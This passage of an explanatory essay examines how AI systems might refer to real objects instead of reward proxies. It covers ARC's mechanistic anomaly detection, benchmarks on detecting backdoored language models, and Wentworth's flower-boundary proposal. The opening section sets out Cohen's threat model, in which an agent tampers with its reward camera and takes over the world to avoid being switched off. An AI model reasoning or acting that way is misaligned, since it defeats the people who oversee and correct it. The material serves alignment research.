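Such an agent would try something like holding a sheet of paper with a number on it between the box and the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the agent rejects the box model. Cohen also assumes that a capable agent with enough possible actions could take lasting control of what the camera records, and would defeat anyone who tried to stop it. On those assumptions, its best plan is to take over the world, because anything less leaves some chance that someone will switch it off or uncover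 the lens.

The argument depends heavily on the second and third assumptions, as some invented numbers show. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, control of the camera would earn 1, and a test gives up at most one step's reward. If the agent gives the camera model a probability of 1% and has a million steps left, it expects to gain 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000,000 = 4,000 from testing. With five steps left, the expected gain is only 0.02, which doesn't justify the reward lost by testing. Nor is the test justified with a million steps left if the camera model has a probability of one in a billion, since the expected gain is then 0.0004. Shortening the agent's horizon, or biasing it heavily against the camera model, would therefore block the argument.

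Cohen accepts that the third assumption fails for some agents. For a program that has only ever encountered chess positions, "winning earns reward" is far simpler than a theory in which a computer on a planet scores chess games. He expects agents that do useful work in the real world to lose this protection, because they need to understand cameras and computers anyway.

The interviewers suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. But this message also has to reach the agent through some channel, such as a second button. The camera model then becomes "the number that the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button", which again fits all the data. The exception makes the model slightly more complicated, and Cohen is interested in whether such tricks could add enough complexity for the agent to ignore the camera model.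 But one exception covers every case marked with the same button, so thousands more of these examples would not make the model any less plausible.

Other critics deny that a trained agent must care about reward. A monk may predict that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it, because he doesn't want to become someone who cares about the drug. Cohen replies that some tasks can't be done well without pursuing reward deliberately. If an agent gets fifty attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games, it has to use reward to find out what counts as success. This reply seems right, but it shows only that the agent must treat reward as evidence. An agent could treat reward as evidence about the box and discard that evidence once it noticed the paper. Cohen's example doesn't rule out such an agent, though ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that training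 will produce one.

The agent in the thought experiment also knows where the box is, since it has to know this to cover it. The camera model is the correct theory of its reward, because the reward is calculated from the camera image. The designers make the mistake when they use "whatever determines the reward" as a substitute for their goal. To avoid this, they need a way to pick out the box, or the apricot, inside the agent's model of the world.

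### Gliders

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI alignment, has proposed a way to do this. Its method is to find a pattern in the sensor readings that would be surprising without the object, work out why the agent's model predicts the pattern, and treat that reason as the pointer to the object.

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* gives an example set in Conway's Game of Life. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. The scientists in the example know nothing about the rules or about gliders. They have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor reports at every step whether its own cell is alive.

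Each sensor fires on 0.1% of timesteps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of timesteps. The scientists find that this happens on 0.01% of timesteps, a hundred times as often. They guess that something travels from A to B and call it a "glider", without knowing what one looks like. A real glider takes 25 × 4 = 100 steps to make the trip.

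The scientists then train a generative model on their sensor records. In the example, the trained model happens to work by filling a large grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, running the rules for 1,000 steps and outputting the readings the two sensors would give. It correctly predicts the surplus of paired firings, so something inside it must produce the extra pairs.

To find out what relates the two sensors, ARC uses heuristic arguments, which are step-by-step estimates that treat events as independent until someone points out a reason not to. The crudest argument treats every cell as independent at every step. It predicts that 5% of cells are alive after one step and about 0.75% after two, but it doesn't explain why the two sensors would be related. A better argument includes the possibility of a glider. The random starting grid contains the five cells of a glider with a probability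 of about 0.004% per cell. Most of the space ahead of the glider is probably empty, and if so, the rules carry it through A and then, 100 steps later, through B.

This predicts paired firings on about 0.004% of timesteps. The estimate is less than half the true rate, partly because it leaves out gliders that form later, but it is 40 times the rate expected if the firings were independent.

### Turning the explanation into a detector

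In the explanation, a glider often appears and nothing gets in its way. To check a new pair of firings, a program examines the model's simulation to see whether both happened this time. If they did, a glider caused the firings. If not, the firings were a coincidence or had some other cause. In an example this small, a scientist could read the explanation and learn what a glider is, but ARC wants the check to run automatically because nobody can read an explanation that involves trillions of parameters.

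The method depends on the kind of model the scientists have trained. A model that had only memorised how often the sensors fire together, like the table of four probabilities in the coin game, would predict the same surplus. The scientists would explain its predictions by citing a stored number, not a glider.

Real explanations also contain more than one reason. An acorn, a small pattern that grows into a large cloud of debris, might occasionally set off both sensors with the right delay. Suppose that gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation between the sensors and acorns for the other 0.01%. A detector that accepted every case the whole explanation covers would classify acorns as gliders. ARC's solution is to set a threshold, say 99.9%, and look for any part of the explanation that accounts for at least that much of the training data but doesn't cover the new case. The part without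 acorns accounts for 99.99%, so the detector flags every pair of firings that an acorn caused.

The scientists have to choose the threshold carefully. If a billion equally common mechanisms produced the correlation and the scientists were willing to ignore one part in a billion, they could drop any single mechanism, and the detector could flag normal cases. Splitting arguments causes another problem. Every new case has some feature that was rare in training, such as a particular arrangement of distant cells. Someone could split the glider argument into one version for grids with that feature and another for grids without it, then drop the version that covers the new case, so the detector would flag everything. ARC hopes to forbid such splits because the glider argument doesn't depend on the extra feature, but it had not worked out how.

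### The latest common cause

A glider gun is a pattern that sends out one glider after another. Its gliders are ordinary, but in the explanation from training, gliders form by chance in the starting grid. The gun's gliders didn't form that way, so the detector flags them. It detects anything unusual, although the scientists wanted it to detect gliders.

An agent with one sensor may be unable to single out a particular cause of its reading. The gun, the glider and the last change to a cell before the reading all cause the sensor to fire, and a single reading gives no reason to choose one over the others. Functional theories of reference had trouble with the same choice between near and distant causes. A second sensor helps because fewer things cause both readings. A change right next to sensor B, for example, affects only B. The gun and the glider each affect both sensors, and ARC proposes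 choosing the glider because it is the latest common cause.

An example with numbers shows what "latest" adds. Suppose that half of the gun's gliders hit debris before they reach A, and that the space between A and B is clear. If we know only that the gun is running, each sensor has a 50% chance of firing for any one glider. If the sensors were independent, both would fire 25% of the time. They actually both fire 50% of the time, so the gun explains only part of the correlation. If we know that a glider has reached A with clear space ahead, no correlation is left to explain.

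ARC turns this into a stricter search over explanations that account for both the correlation in the training data and, separately, each sensor's firing in the new case. The detector flags the case if any of these explanations fails to account for the connection between the two firings. If the glider came from a gun, any explanation of why B fired must include a glider passing A and meeting no debris. Together with the general rule learned from training, this explains the pair, so the detector should accept it. If one glider hit A and a different one hit B, an explanation can account for each firing without connecting them, so the detector flags the pair.

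Paul Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ARC, November 2022) applies the same idea to a diamond in a vault. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, means getting a model to report what it knows but its sensors don't show.) A camera films the diamond, which rests on a pressure-sensing plate. The training data contain no robberies. If an AI system later protects the diamond in some clever new way, a simple anomaly detector might flag this as readily as it would flag a robber tampering with both sensors. But the defence keeps the diamond safe, and the safe diamond then affects the camera and the plate as it always did.

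A robber who tampers with both the camera and the plate is also a common cause of their readings. The method should reject him anyway, because an explanation can include his effect on each sensor, leave out the correlation he creates between them, and still account for everything in training. It has to include the correlation that the diamond creates, however.

This reply assumes that one can say how much of a correlation is present in a single case, although a correlation is normally a property of many cases. ARC thought this made sense for cumulant propagation, an estimation method that tracks averages, variances and higher-order statistics through a computation. It did not know whether the idea would work more generally.

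Extra readings can help distinguish a faulty sensor from a real change. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026), a paper from outside alignment, represents the two as different interventions on a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. In the garden, a sensor might report dry soil after heavy rain. If the plants wilt, the soil is probably dry and something kept the rain out, but if they stay upright, the sensor is probably wrong.

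### Which strawberries count?

For Yudkowsky's strawberry, the starting point is a correlation between observations. The same objects tend to have a certain shape, a red colour, a green stem, seeds and a particular taste. ARC counts something as a strawberry if every explanation that covers 99.9999% of this correlation in the training data also covers the object on the plate. These are its verdicts:

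| Object on the plate | Strawberry? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory imitation with the right look and taste | No | Someone designed it to produce the same observations |
| An atom-by-atom replica | No | A copying machine brought the properties together |
| A berry grown from a synthetic copy of a strawberry's genome | No | Laboratory synthesis brought the genes together |
| A strawberry that a robot picked in a field | Yes | The properties arose, and lasted, in the usual way |
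| A field strawberry that someone smashed and then rebuilt | No, though this depends on the definition | The repair preserved the properties |

The method was built to handle the imitation, and it does so well if the observations are strict enough to keep fakes out of the training data. Its verdict on the robot-picked berry is less certain than it looks. If no robot had ever picked a strawberry before, the berry would have reached the plate in an unusual way, and the verdict would depend on whether the latest common cause can be made to work.

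ARC's post says the verdict on the replica looked like a bug at first, but defends it as exactly right. It gives the example of a passenger who asks an AI to take them somewhere. The passenger would not accept being killed and replaced by a perfect copy at the destination.

That defence is convincing when the target is an individual object. If the robot's owner wants this flower, a perfect copy won't do, because it is a different flower. The same is true of the diamond in the vault. It normally looks the same from one frame to the next because its arrangement of atoms withstands small disturbances. If a robber swaps in an atom-for-atom replica, the picture stays the same for a different reason, so the method flags the swap.

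The defence is weaker for kinds of object. Someone who wants a strawberry to eat has no obvious reason to refuse the replica, and even less to refuse a berry from a plant with a synthetic genome. Growers already clone strawberry plants from runners, and the method accepts those berries if cloning is common in the training data. It would accept the synthetic ones too if they became common. So whether the method counts something as a strawberry depends partly on how often people have produced strawberries that way, which is not part of what most people mean by the word. The strictness may still be sensible as a safety measure, since refusing a good strawberry usually does less harm than accepting a fake.

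The strawberry test also identifies a kind of object, not an individual one, because any two berries from the same field pass it. To refer to one flower, the robot would need a correlation that only that flower produces, such as the match between Monday's outlined pixels and the pixels a second later. The match between Monday's pixels and Friday's is harder to use, because the flower has opened and moved by Friday.

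### Tests and present state

ARC calls the general task mechanistic anomaly detection. Given a model and trusted examples, the task is to decide whether the model produces its output on a new input for the usual reasons. This differs from looking for unusual inputs, because how strange an input looks doesn't show whether the model processes it in the usual way. Christiano suggested practising on backdoors, where an attacker trains a model to misbehave whenever a hidden trigger appears. He also proposed a direct test with gliders on a 100 by 100 grid, where a detector must distinguish one glider that crosses both sensors from two gliders that happen to have the right timing.

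Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, ran a broad test of anomaly detectors on two fairly small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained the models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group ("Alice-like" names) and by a faulty rule when it contained a name from another ("Bob-like" names). The detectors learned only from the models' internal activity on easy questions with Alice-like names. They then had to identify when the models used the faulty rule on harder questions, with names that weren't in the detectors' training data.

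The score was the chance that a detector rates a random Bob-like case as more anomalous than a random Alice-like one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. No detector worked for every model and task. On arithmetic, the best detectors scored close to 1 for both models. On questions about city populations, the average detector scored 0.91 for Mistral but 0.49 for Llama, even though Llama had learned the faulty behaviour on those questions.

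The most interesting cases for the problem of reference are those in which the correct method and the faulty rule give the same answer for different reasons. One standard detector, which measures how far a model's internal activity lies from its usual range, scored 0.83 on these cases for Mistral and 0.75 for Llama. These scores are encouraging, but the detectors may have picked up the type of name instead of the faulty reasoning. An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, detection became harder in most cases, often much harder.

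Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, present a newer method that detects backdoors better than earlier ones. It measures how well a small set of trusted examples accounts for a model's output, and treats a failure to account for it as a warning. In image models, the method averaged 0.93 on a standard measure of defence across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. It also improved on earlier methods for several backdoors in language models, including models attackers had altered to hide the backdoor.

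Neither test used explanations in ARC's sense. They show that unusual processing often leaves traces that statistics can detect, but a backdoor has a sharp boundary that an attacker created on purpose. The line between a protected diamond and a well-faked one may be much harder to find. Neither study tested accepting an ordinary glider from an unusual source, which is the part of ARC's proposal that matters most for reference.

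ARC's researchers have also considered another sign of tampering: if someone fakes two camera feeds, undoing half of their work makes the cameras disagree. Undoing half of an honest effort to guard a diamond may let the diamond disappear, but the cameras still agree about whether it is there. This test fails if a robber is also attacking the cameras, because undoing half of an honest defence then leaves one camera showing the real scene and the other a fake. ARC had no solution for that case.

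The original idea has since become peripheral to ARC's work. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan. He writes that nobody has turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that he could not begin to explain how it would work, though many of his colleagues are still optimistic. ARC now concentrates on the earlier step of predicting a neural network's behaviour by analysing its workings, at least as accurately as by running it on random samples.

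Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He still believes that a good explanation of a regularity would let people define an AI's goals in terms of the regularity's cause. But ARC has done little on this recently, because he expects the main obstacle to be finding such explanations.

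## How can a boundary drawn once keep picking out the same object?

Wentworth suggests in *Pointing to a Flower* that an agent can match Friday's flower to Monday's by its internal structure instead of its appearance. The arrangement of a flower's veins and cells changes little from day to day and is unique to that flower.

He set up the problem without sensors. A computer simulates every molecule in a garden. At time zero, a user draws a boundary around one flower and gives no further help. At any later time, a program should be able to draw a box around that flower, render a picture of it without the background, or list the particles inside it. Meanwhile, the flower exchanges most of its molecules with its surroundings, moves about among similar flowers, and blooms or wilts. If the flower has died and rotted away, the program may return an error.

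Unlike the garden robot, the program can look up the position of any molecule. But nothing in the simulation is labelled "flower", so someone still has to specify which molecules belong to the flower on Friday. With that answer, the robot's designers would also know what the robot should infer from its pixels.

### Definitions that lose the flower

Wentworth considers six simple definitions and gives a counterexample to each.

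| The flower is... | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| the molecules inside the boundary at time zero | The flower replaces most of its molecules |
| whatever is in that same place later | The flower moves |
| whatever looks like the original in a rendered image | The flower blooms or wilts, and other flowers look like it |
| one instance of a recurring pattern | The garden may contain no other flowers |
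| the dense region connected to the original one through space and time | Someone dunks the flower in a bucket of water |
| the cells with the original DNA, and anything within a few microns of them | Someone enlarges the flower by expansion microscopy |

Water is dense too, so in a bucket of water the "flower" would spread to fill the bucket. Expansion microscopy swells a specimen to reveal its fine structure and bursts its cells, but we would still call a flower treated this way the same flower. The DNA definition also fails for clones and doesn't apply to teacups. One reader defended the fourth definition as roughly what the human brain uses, an objection in line with Bayesian theories of pattern learning.

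Another reader thought that image recognition had nearly solved the problem. Wentworth replied that a network trained to recognise flowers doesn't represent two flowers that look alike as different objects. The reader then pointed to commercial tracking systems that use an object's history to tell identical twins apart. These systems show that following an individual is feasible, but they don't define what counts as following the right one. Wentworth also wanted a definition that would still work if the simulation switched from classical to quantum physics, which would be difficult to achieve with a network trained on pictures.

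### The smallest summary

His own definition starts from a general account of abstraction. It divides the variables of the low-level model into three groups: X, the variables inside the boundary; Y, the variables far away; and Z, the noisy variables in between. The noise in Z destroys most of the information about X before it can reach Y. The part that gets through is the summary, f(X). In symbols,

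P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

so anyone who knows the summary can learn nothing more about Y from the other details of X. A flower's summary includes the shape of its surface, which affects air currents, raindrops, insects and the image in an onlooker's eye. It leaves out the positions of individual cells, which nobody can find out without a microscope or a scalpel.

The boundary extends through time as well as space, specifying which variables count as the flower at each moment. The user's outline fixes only the first moment. Suppose the flower leans to the left and the boundary stays where it was. The variables that describe the flower later on then count as far away. Its cells keep roughly the same arrangement, so their positions at time zero carry a great deal of information about those variables, and f(X) has to include all of it. If the boundary follows the flower, the cells stay inside it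 and f(X) can leave out their arrangement.

*Pointing to a Flower* therefore proposes that the true flower is whatever lies inside the boundary with the locally smallest summary. "Locally" means that any small change to the boundary, with the outline at time zero held fixed, makes the summary larger. A contrived boundary, such as one that follows every particle that ever interacts with the flower, might have an even smaller summary. Wentworth excludes such boundaries by minimising the sum of the boundary's complexity and the information in the summary.

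The proposal handles the counterexamples in the table. Molecules can enter and leave the flower because the lasting information is in their arrangement. Water scrambles the fine detail around a flower at least as well as air does. An expanded specimen keeps the relative arrangement of its parts, which is what makes expansion useful. When the flower rots, the arrangement disappears and the boundary can end.

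An agent can use this definition without knowing the arrangement. It only needs a model in which some hidden structure exists and persists. For example, a person looking at a flower through a window doesn't know how its veins run, but expects them to run the same way tomorrow.

### Ten cells on a line

To make the comparison concrete, imagine a long row of cells, most of which contain noise, a new random bit at every step. Ten neighbouring cells form a block. Each has a hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the block is equally likely to be red or blue. At every step the block jumps 20 cells to the right, keeping its hidden bits and colour. A distant camera records the colour but can't detect the hidden bits. Cells within five places of the boundary count as nearby, and everything beyond them counts as far away.

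A user outlines the block at time zero. If the boundary moves with the block, the colour is the only thing inside it that affects anything far away, so the summary is 1 bit. If the boundary stays put, one step later the block is far away with the same ten hidden bits, so the summary has to contain those ten bits and the colour, 11 bits in total.

Real structure is less stable, so let each hidden bit flip with a probability of 0.1 at every step. A cell's bits before and after a step then share 0.53 bits of information, just as the coin and its first flip did. Ten cells share 5.3 bits, and the colour adds 1 bit, for a total of 6.3 bits for the stationary boundary.

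| Boundary | Hidden bits never flip | Hidden bits flip with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the block | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Stays put | 11 bits | 6.3 bits |
| Follows the block for a while, then stops | 11 bits | 6.3 bits |
| Follows the block but loses one cell on the way | 2 bits | 1.5 bits |

A boundary that follows the object and later stops is as bad as one that never follows it, because the future of each hidden bit depends on its past only through its latest value. Losing even one of the object's cells makes the summary larger. Adding a noise cell leaves the summary the same, so only the complexity penalty counts against adding one.

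The last column measures mutual information, but it could instead have measured the entropy of a summary that keeps everything relevant to the block's next state. Such a summary has to list all ten bits, because each one helps predict that state. Its entropy would be 11 bits even if the chance of a flip were 0.49, when each cell keeps only about 0.0003 bits from one step to the next, but would suddenly drop to 1 bit at 0.5. Wentworth doesn't choose between the two measures in his post. Mutual information seems better because it falls gradually as the hidden structure becomes less stable.

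The example also shows that a boundary has almost nothing to follow when an object's insides change as fast as the object crosses the nearby zone. Suppose the block moves slowly, and ten steps pass between its last moment inside a stationary boundary and its first moment far away. By then each hidden bit has a 45% chance of differing from its old value, and the ten cells together share only 0.08 bits with their old values. The summary for the stationary boundary is 1.08 bits, hardly worse than 1.

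The penalty for complexity can also favor the wrong boundary. If the block moves left or right at random, a boundary that lists its position at every step needs one extra bit per step. After a dozen steps, the list has added more than the ten bits it saves, so a boundary that stays put scores better. A flower has so much fine structure that the list would still save more bits than it adds for a long time. A better remedy would be to describe the boundary by a rule, such as "follow the cells whose hidden bits match", which doesn't get longer with every step. But the post gives no measure of complexity, and the choice of measure can change which boundary scores best.

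### Half a flower

The user could also outline only the first five cells of the block. If the boundary moves with them, the summary is the colour alone, because their hidden bits are unrelated to those of the other five. If the boundary stays still, the summary is 6 bits when there are no flips. Half the block passes the test as clearly as the whole block does, and so does any other choice of one or more of the ten cells, for a total of 1,023 possible choices.

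In *Pointing to a Flower*, Wentworth writes that a petal is an object in its own right but "the north half of the flower" is not, because no locally smallest boundary surrounds it. The block can't reproduce this difference because its cells, unlike a flower's, are independent of one another. To imitate a flower, we can have each pair of neighbouring cells also share two hidden bits, much as two pieces of a petal share veins, except that the fifth and sixth cells share only one. Everything outside the boundary now counts as far away, including the rest of the block.

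A boundary around the first five cells then has a summary of 2 bits, the colour and the one shared bit. A boundary around the first four or the first six has a summary of 3 bits. So the first five cells form a local minimum, as a petal might. The first three cells do not, because their boundary can expand to include the fourth cell without increasing the summary, and including the fifth as well reduces it.

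This supports Wentworth's claim, but only if the rest of the flower counts as far away. If the south half counts as nearby, the veins it shares with the north half don't matter, and the north half passes.

The argument also assumes that the outline at time zero can move, but in the original problem it is fixed. Suppose the user outlines the first three cells, and one step later the boundary expands to include the fourth. The fourth cell's hidden bit then adds to the summary, so the best boundary keeps following the original three. Likewise, a search with no outline would not pick out the north half of a flower, but a program could follow it once somebody had pointed to it.

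Wentworth accepted as much in a related case. A reader proposed "the flower except for cell #13749788206", which nobody would normally think of as an object. Wentworth answered that it was odd but well defined, because if someone outlined it and asked him to find it again later, he would know what to do. The same reasoning applies to the half that faces north on Monday. (The phrase "the north half" is a different matter. If the flower turns around, the phrase applies to other cells, while the boundary stays with the old ones.)

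Whether the outline can move matters in practice because people draw badly. Wentworth hoped that a rough outline would be good enough, since a program could adjust it to the nearest local minimum in summary size. This helps when the robot's owner accidentally leaves the edge of a petal outside the outline, but if the owner means only half the flower, perhaps because that half has mildew, the adjustment picks out the wrong object. The adjustment must also stay near the original outline, because a boundary around nothing or around everything has the smallest possible summary, zero bits.

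"This cubic metre of air" is an easier case. If we outline ten noise cells in the row, every boundary that starts there has a summary of zero bits, whether it moves or not. No boundary is better than another, so there is no object to follow. Wentworth makes the same point about real air. Five minutes later, "that cubic metre" might mean the same region, the same molecules, or the region the wind has carried them to, and none of these is the natural meaning.

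The seat of a one-piece plastic chair is an intermediate case. Wentworth suggests that people follow the chair and then locate the seat relative to it. If the chair changed shape drastically, the question of which part was the seat might have no answer.

The proposal has more trouble with scattered objects. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, the host mentioned an object made of random bits of Jupiter, Mars and a hat, and Wentworth agreed that it was a bad abstraction. But suppose the row contains two unrelated blocks and someone outlines both. A boundary that follows the pair has a summary of 2 bits, one for each colour, and the summary grows if the boundary loses either block. Only the penalty for complexity discourages this kind of object, which resembles Lewis's combination of coffee, ink, sparrow and shoe.

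### Copies, ships and fallen petals

One reader asked which of the two cells is the original when a bacterium divides. They thought a good algorithm should be able to report that one flower has become two. Wentworth replied that there would be several locally smallest boundaries, suited to different purposes.

The answer is more definite for the block. Suppose it copies itself and the copies move apart, each with the same ten hidden bits. A boundary that follows one copy leaves the other far away, so its summary is 11 bits. A boundary that follows both has a summary of 1 bit. If the block splits without copying, with five cells going each way, the summary is 6 bits for a boundary around either half and 1 bit for a boundary around both. In each case the best boundary surrounds everything that came from the original. A boundary around one copy is the best only if somebody decides that the other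 copy counts as nearby, which fits Wentworth's remark that the different boundaries correspond to different choices of what is far away.

When a bacterium divides, it is reasonable to say that both of the resulting cells are the original object. The same kind of answer is less reasonable when a flower drops a petal. The fallen petal keeps its veins for days, so a boundary that leaves it out needs a larger summary than one that still includes it. Most people would say that the flower had lost a petal, but the boundary with the smallest summary treats the flower as being in two places. The penalty for complexity might favour the ordinary answer, but only if the more complicated boundary adds more to the penalty than the petal's detail adds to the summary.

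The ship of Theseus, whose crew replaces its planks one by one, raises the same issue. A reader took the proposal to imply that it remains the same ship. If we treat the ship as the block, with each plank as a cell, this depends on what happens to the old planks. If the crew replaces all ten and stores the old ones intact far away, a boundary around the current ship has an 11-bit summary, and one around the old planks has a 1-bit summary. If the crew burns the old planks, their hidden bits are lost and the current ship's summary is also 1 bit. Molecules leaving a flower are more like burnt planks, since a water molecule carries away no record of where it was.

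In the harder version of the puzzle, someone builds a second ship out of the old planks. Wentworth answers that the grain of each plank carries over to the second ship, but the positions of the nails may not. The result depends on whether anything affected by the nails counts as far away. If the builder reproduced the old ship down to the last molecule, he says, the algorithm would clearly classify it as the same ship.

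ARC's method, by contrast, rejects even a perfect replica. The boundary proposal requires only that the detail carry over, so an object can persist by being copied just as it can by being left alone. ARC's result seems closer to what people mean by one particular flower, but the boundary proposal better explains how a flower can survive changes it has never undergone before.

Another reader concluded from cases like these, including teleportation, that the question has no objectively correct answer and that a program should return "not applicable" for them. Wentworth distinguished the answer from the algorithm. The right algorithm may find several equally good boundaries, and he thought this happened mostly where people hesitate too. Division and the second ship fit that pattern, but fallen petals don't, because people rarely hesitate over them.

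### What counts as far away?

The proposal relies on uncertainty. If physics is deterministic and an observer knows the position of every molecule, the observer has no uncertainty left to reduce, so all mutual information is zero and every boundary is equally good. *Pointing to a Flower* mentions quantum randomness, random starting conditions and an observer's ignorance as possible sources of uncertainty. Wentworth was not quite satisfied with ignorance, because a superintelligence that knew every molecule's position should still be able to think about flowers.

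Wentworth suggests bringing in causes, so that the summary must also include whatever is needed to predict the far-away variables after an intervention. In the row of cells, flipping a hidden bit by hand changes the block's later state but not the camera's record. A stationary boundary therefore still needs 11 bits and a moving one still needs 1, even for an observer who knows everything. This works well in the example, but Wentworth called part of his argument, that chaos would make small interventions look like noise, very hand-wavy.

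Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked why anyone in a deterministic world would be uncertain. Wentworth answered that observers are small parts of the world and measure it with imprecise instruments. With billiard balls, each collision roughly doubles any error in the angle of a ball's path. If an error in position grows at the same rate, a one-nanometre error reaches the width of a ball after about 26 collisions. A person's atoms also can't record both their own state and that of every other atom in the universe. So real observers always have some uncertainty, even if an ideal one would have none.

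A physicist three metres away might map the inside of the flower from microwaves passing through it, in which case the fine detail isn't confined to the flower. Wentworth replies that a boundary divides the model's variables and need not be a surface in space, so we can count the microwaves as nearby. When they hit something else, noise soon wipes out the detail they carried, unless someone has set up an instrument to detect them. He adds that in practice the far-away variables are the ones inside other objects, so microwaves matter only if they carry detail intact from one object to another.

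The exception for instruments creates a problem. Suppose that at time zero someone scans the block and writes its ten hidden bits in a distant notebook. A boundary that follows the block now needs a summary of 11 bits, because the notebook depends on all ten hidden bits. A boundary that stays put also needs 11 bits, and it is simpler. The scan alone has removed the proposal's reason to follow the block. Counting the notebook as nearby would restore the difference, but then someone has to find every such record and exclude it.

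In the post, what counts as far away depends mostly on physical distance, adjusted for the observer's interests. Wentworth imagines a culture with a word for the north half of a flower, perhaps because that half gets more sun, so people can learn something about their surroundings from it. He holds that an observer's interests affect which of the possible objects they pick out, but can't turn a random chunk of space into an object. In the slides for a later talk, Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, each variable has its own set of nearby variables, and whoever builds the model chooses those sets.

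On AXRP, Wentworth described distance in terms of nested Markov blankets, layers that any influence must pass through on its way out. The nesting orders things as nearer or farther without measuring how far, and the result can depend on direction. Filan gave the example of a house with two antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Each beam carries different information about the house. Wentworth accepted that different directions could yield different abstractions.

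*The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth's result about such layers, shows that over a long enough distance, only information that every layer passes on perfectly survives. This limit gives "far away" a precise meaning, but not one that works for following the flower. In the row of cells with flips, the colour survives for ever and the hidden bits fade, so in the limit a boundary that lost the block long ago has the same 1-bit summary as one that never lost it. Following an object depends on detail that lasts for a while and then disappears, as a flower's veins do. "Far away" therefore has to be far enough for air to scramble the detail, but not so far that the flower has had time to change completely, and the proposal doesn't say how to find that range.

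### Was the wave test ever run?

Simulating every molecule in a garden was infeasible, so Wentworth proposed a test that needed less computation: following a wave. The particles in a wave change as it travels. It moves relative to other waves, obstacles and friction alter its shape, and there may or may not be similar waves around it. The block can also be seen as a simple wave, a pattern that moves along a row of fixed cells as they pass on their bits.

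Wentworth seems never to have published a result for this test. His main experiment the following year, in *Computing Natural Abstractions* (2021), used a random network of 50,000 variables, each a weighted sum of a few neighbours plus Gaussian noise. He picked two distant neighbourhoods, of 109 and 129 variables, and found that at most seven numbers, and probably three, captured everything in one neighbourhood that was relevant to the other. When he enlarged a neighbourhood, the summary stayed the same size even though the neighbourhood's edge contained more variables. When he compared the first neighbourhood with a third one, two of the three main summary variables were nearly the same.

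These results support the claim that distant parts of a system need only a small summary of each other. They don't test the flower proposal, because nothing in the network moved and Wentworth chose the neighbourhoods in advance instead of having a program search for the best boundary.

By September 2021 he had found out why more realistic tests were so hard. He explained in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) that exactly calculating the information that reaches distant variables is #P-complete in general, so it is at least as hard as NP-complete problems. He had hoped to approximate complicated systems by treating small regions as linear. But chaos determines which information gets wiped out and can't be recognised from a small region, so the approximation fails where it is needed, and he went back to theory. In *… Wait, our models of semantics should inform fluid mechanics?!?*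 (2024), Wentworth and Lorell still expected their account of objects to extend to eddies in a fluid, but they reported no test.

A smooth wave may also be a poor test, because the proposal follows an object by its hidden detail and a smooth wave has very little. If we remove the ten hidden bits from the block and leave only its colour, a boundary that follows the block and one that stays put both have a summary of 1 bit, so the proposal gives no reason to prefer the one that follows. Failure with smooth waves would therefore be only weak evidence that the proposal fails for flowers. A turbulent eddy would be a better test because it has plenty of fine structure, but its chaos makes the calculation harder.

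Wentworth and Lorell's later account of a single object, in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (2024), drops the search for a boundary. It describes a simulated teacup by its geometry, meaning the position and orientation of each particle relative to one reference particle, and by the trajectory of that reference particle. The saving is large. For 1,000 particles over 1,000 steps, with six numbers for each position and orientation, a full record takes six million numbers, while geometry and trajectory together take about 12,000. The geometry stays the same as the cup moves, so it can identify the cup at different times. (The formal version of this idea uses natural latents.)

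But the account assumes that the simulation contains only one rigid object. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that if there were several, "the geometry" would become a single variable describing all of them. To follow one teacup among others, a program would first have to know which particles belong to that teacup, which is what the boundary was meant to determine.

The nearest thing to the wave test comes from a different line of research. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) describes an algorithm that labels each small element of a system as inside an object, on its boundary or outside it. The labels can change over time, so an object can move through a fixed medium or exchange matter with its surroundings, as waves and flames do. In simulations of a burning fuse, where the flame moves but the material stays in place, the algorithm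 correctly labelled the parts without being given an outline.

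## Can an algorithm find an object's boundary in data?

Beck and Ramstead's algorithm could label the burning fuse without an outline because it looks for a Markov blanket, a set of variables that makes the variables inside it conditionally independent of those outside. If objects have blankets and a program can find them, the garden robot could divide the flower bed into flowers by itself, and its owner would only have to choose one.

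### The blanket of one variable

Suppose a flower may be short of water. Dry soil can cause a shortage, and a shortage makes the flower droop, but so does heat. Rain affects the soil. A potted plant on the terrace, which somebody waters by hand, also droops in the heat. A graph of this has an arrow from each cause to its effect:

rain → dry soil → shortage → drooping ← heat → potted plant drooping

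*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) defines a variable's Markov blanket as its parents, its children and the other parents of its children. The shortage's blanket is therefore the dry soil, the drooping and the heat. Rain and the potted plant are outside it.

Let dry soil cause a shortage with probability 0.8. A flower that is short of water droops with probability 0.9 in any weather, while a well-watered one droops with probability 0.6 on a hot day and 0.1 on a cool one. If the soil is dry, the day is hot and the flower is drooping, Bayes' rule gives

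P(shortage | dry, drooping, hot) = (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.86

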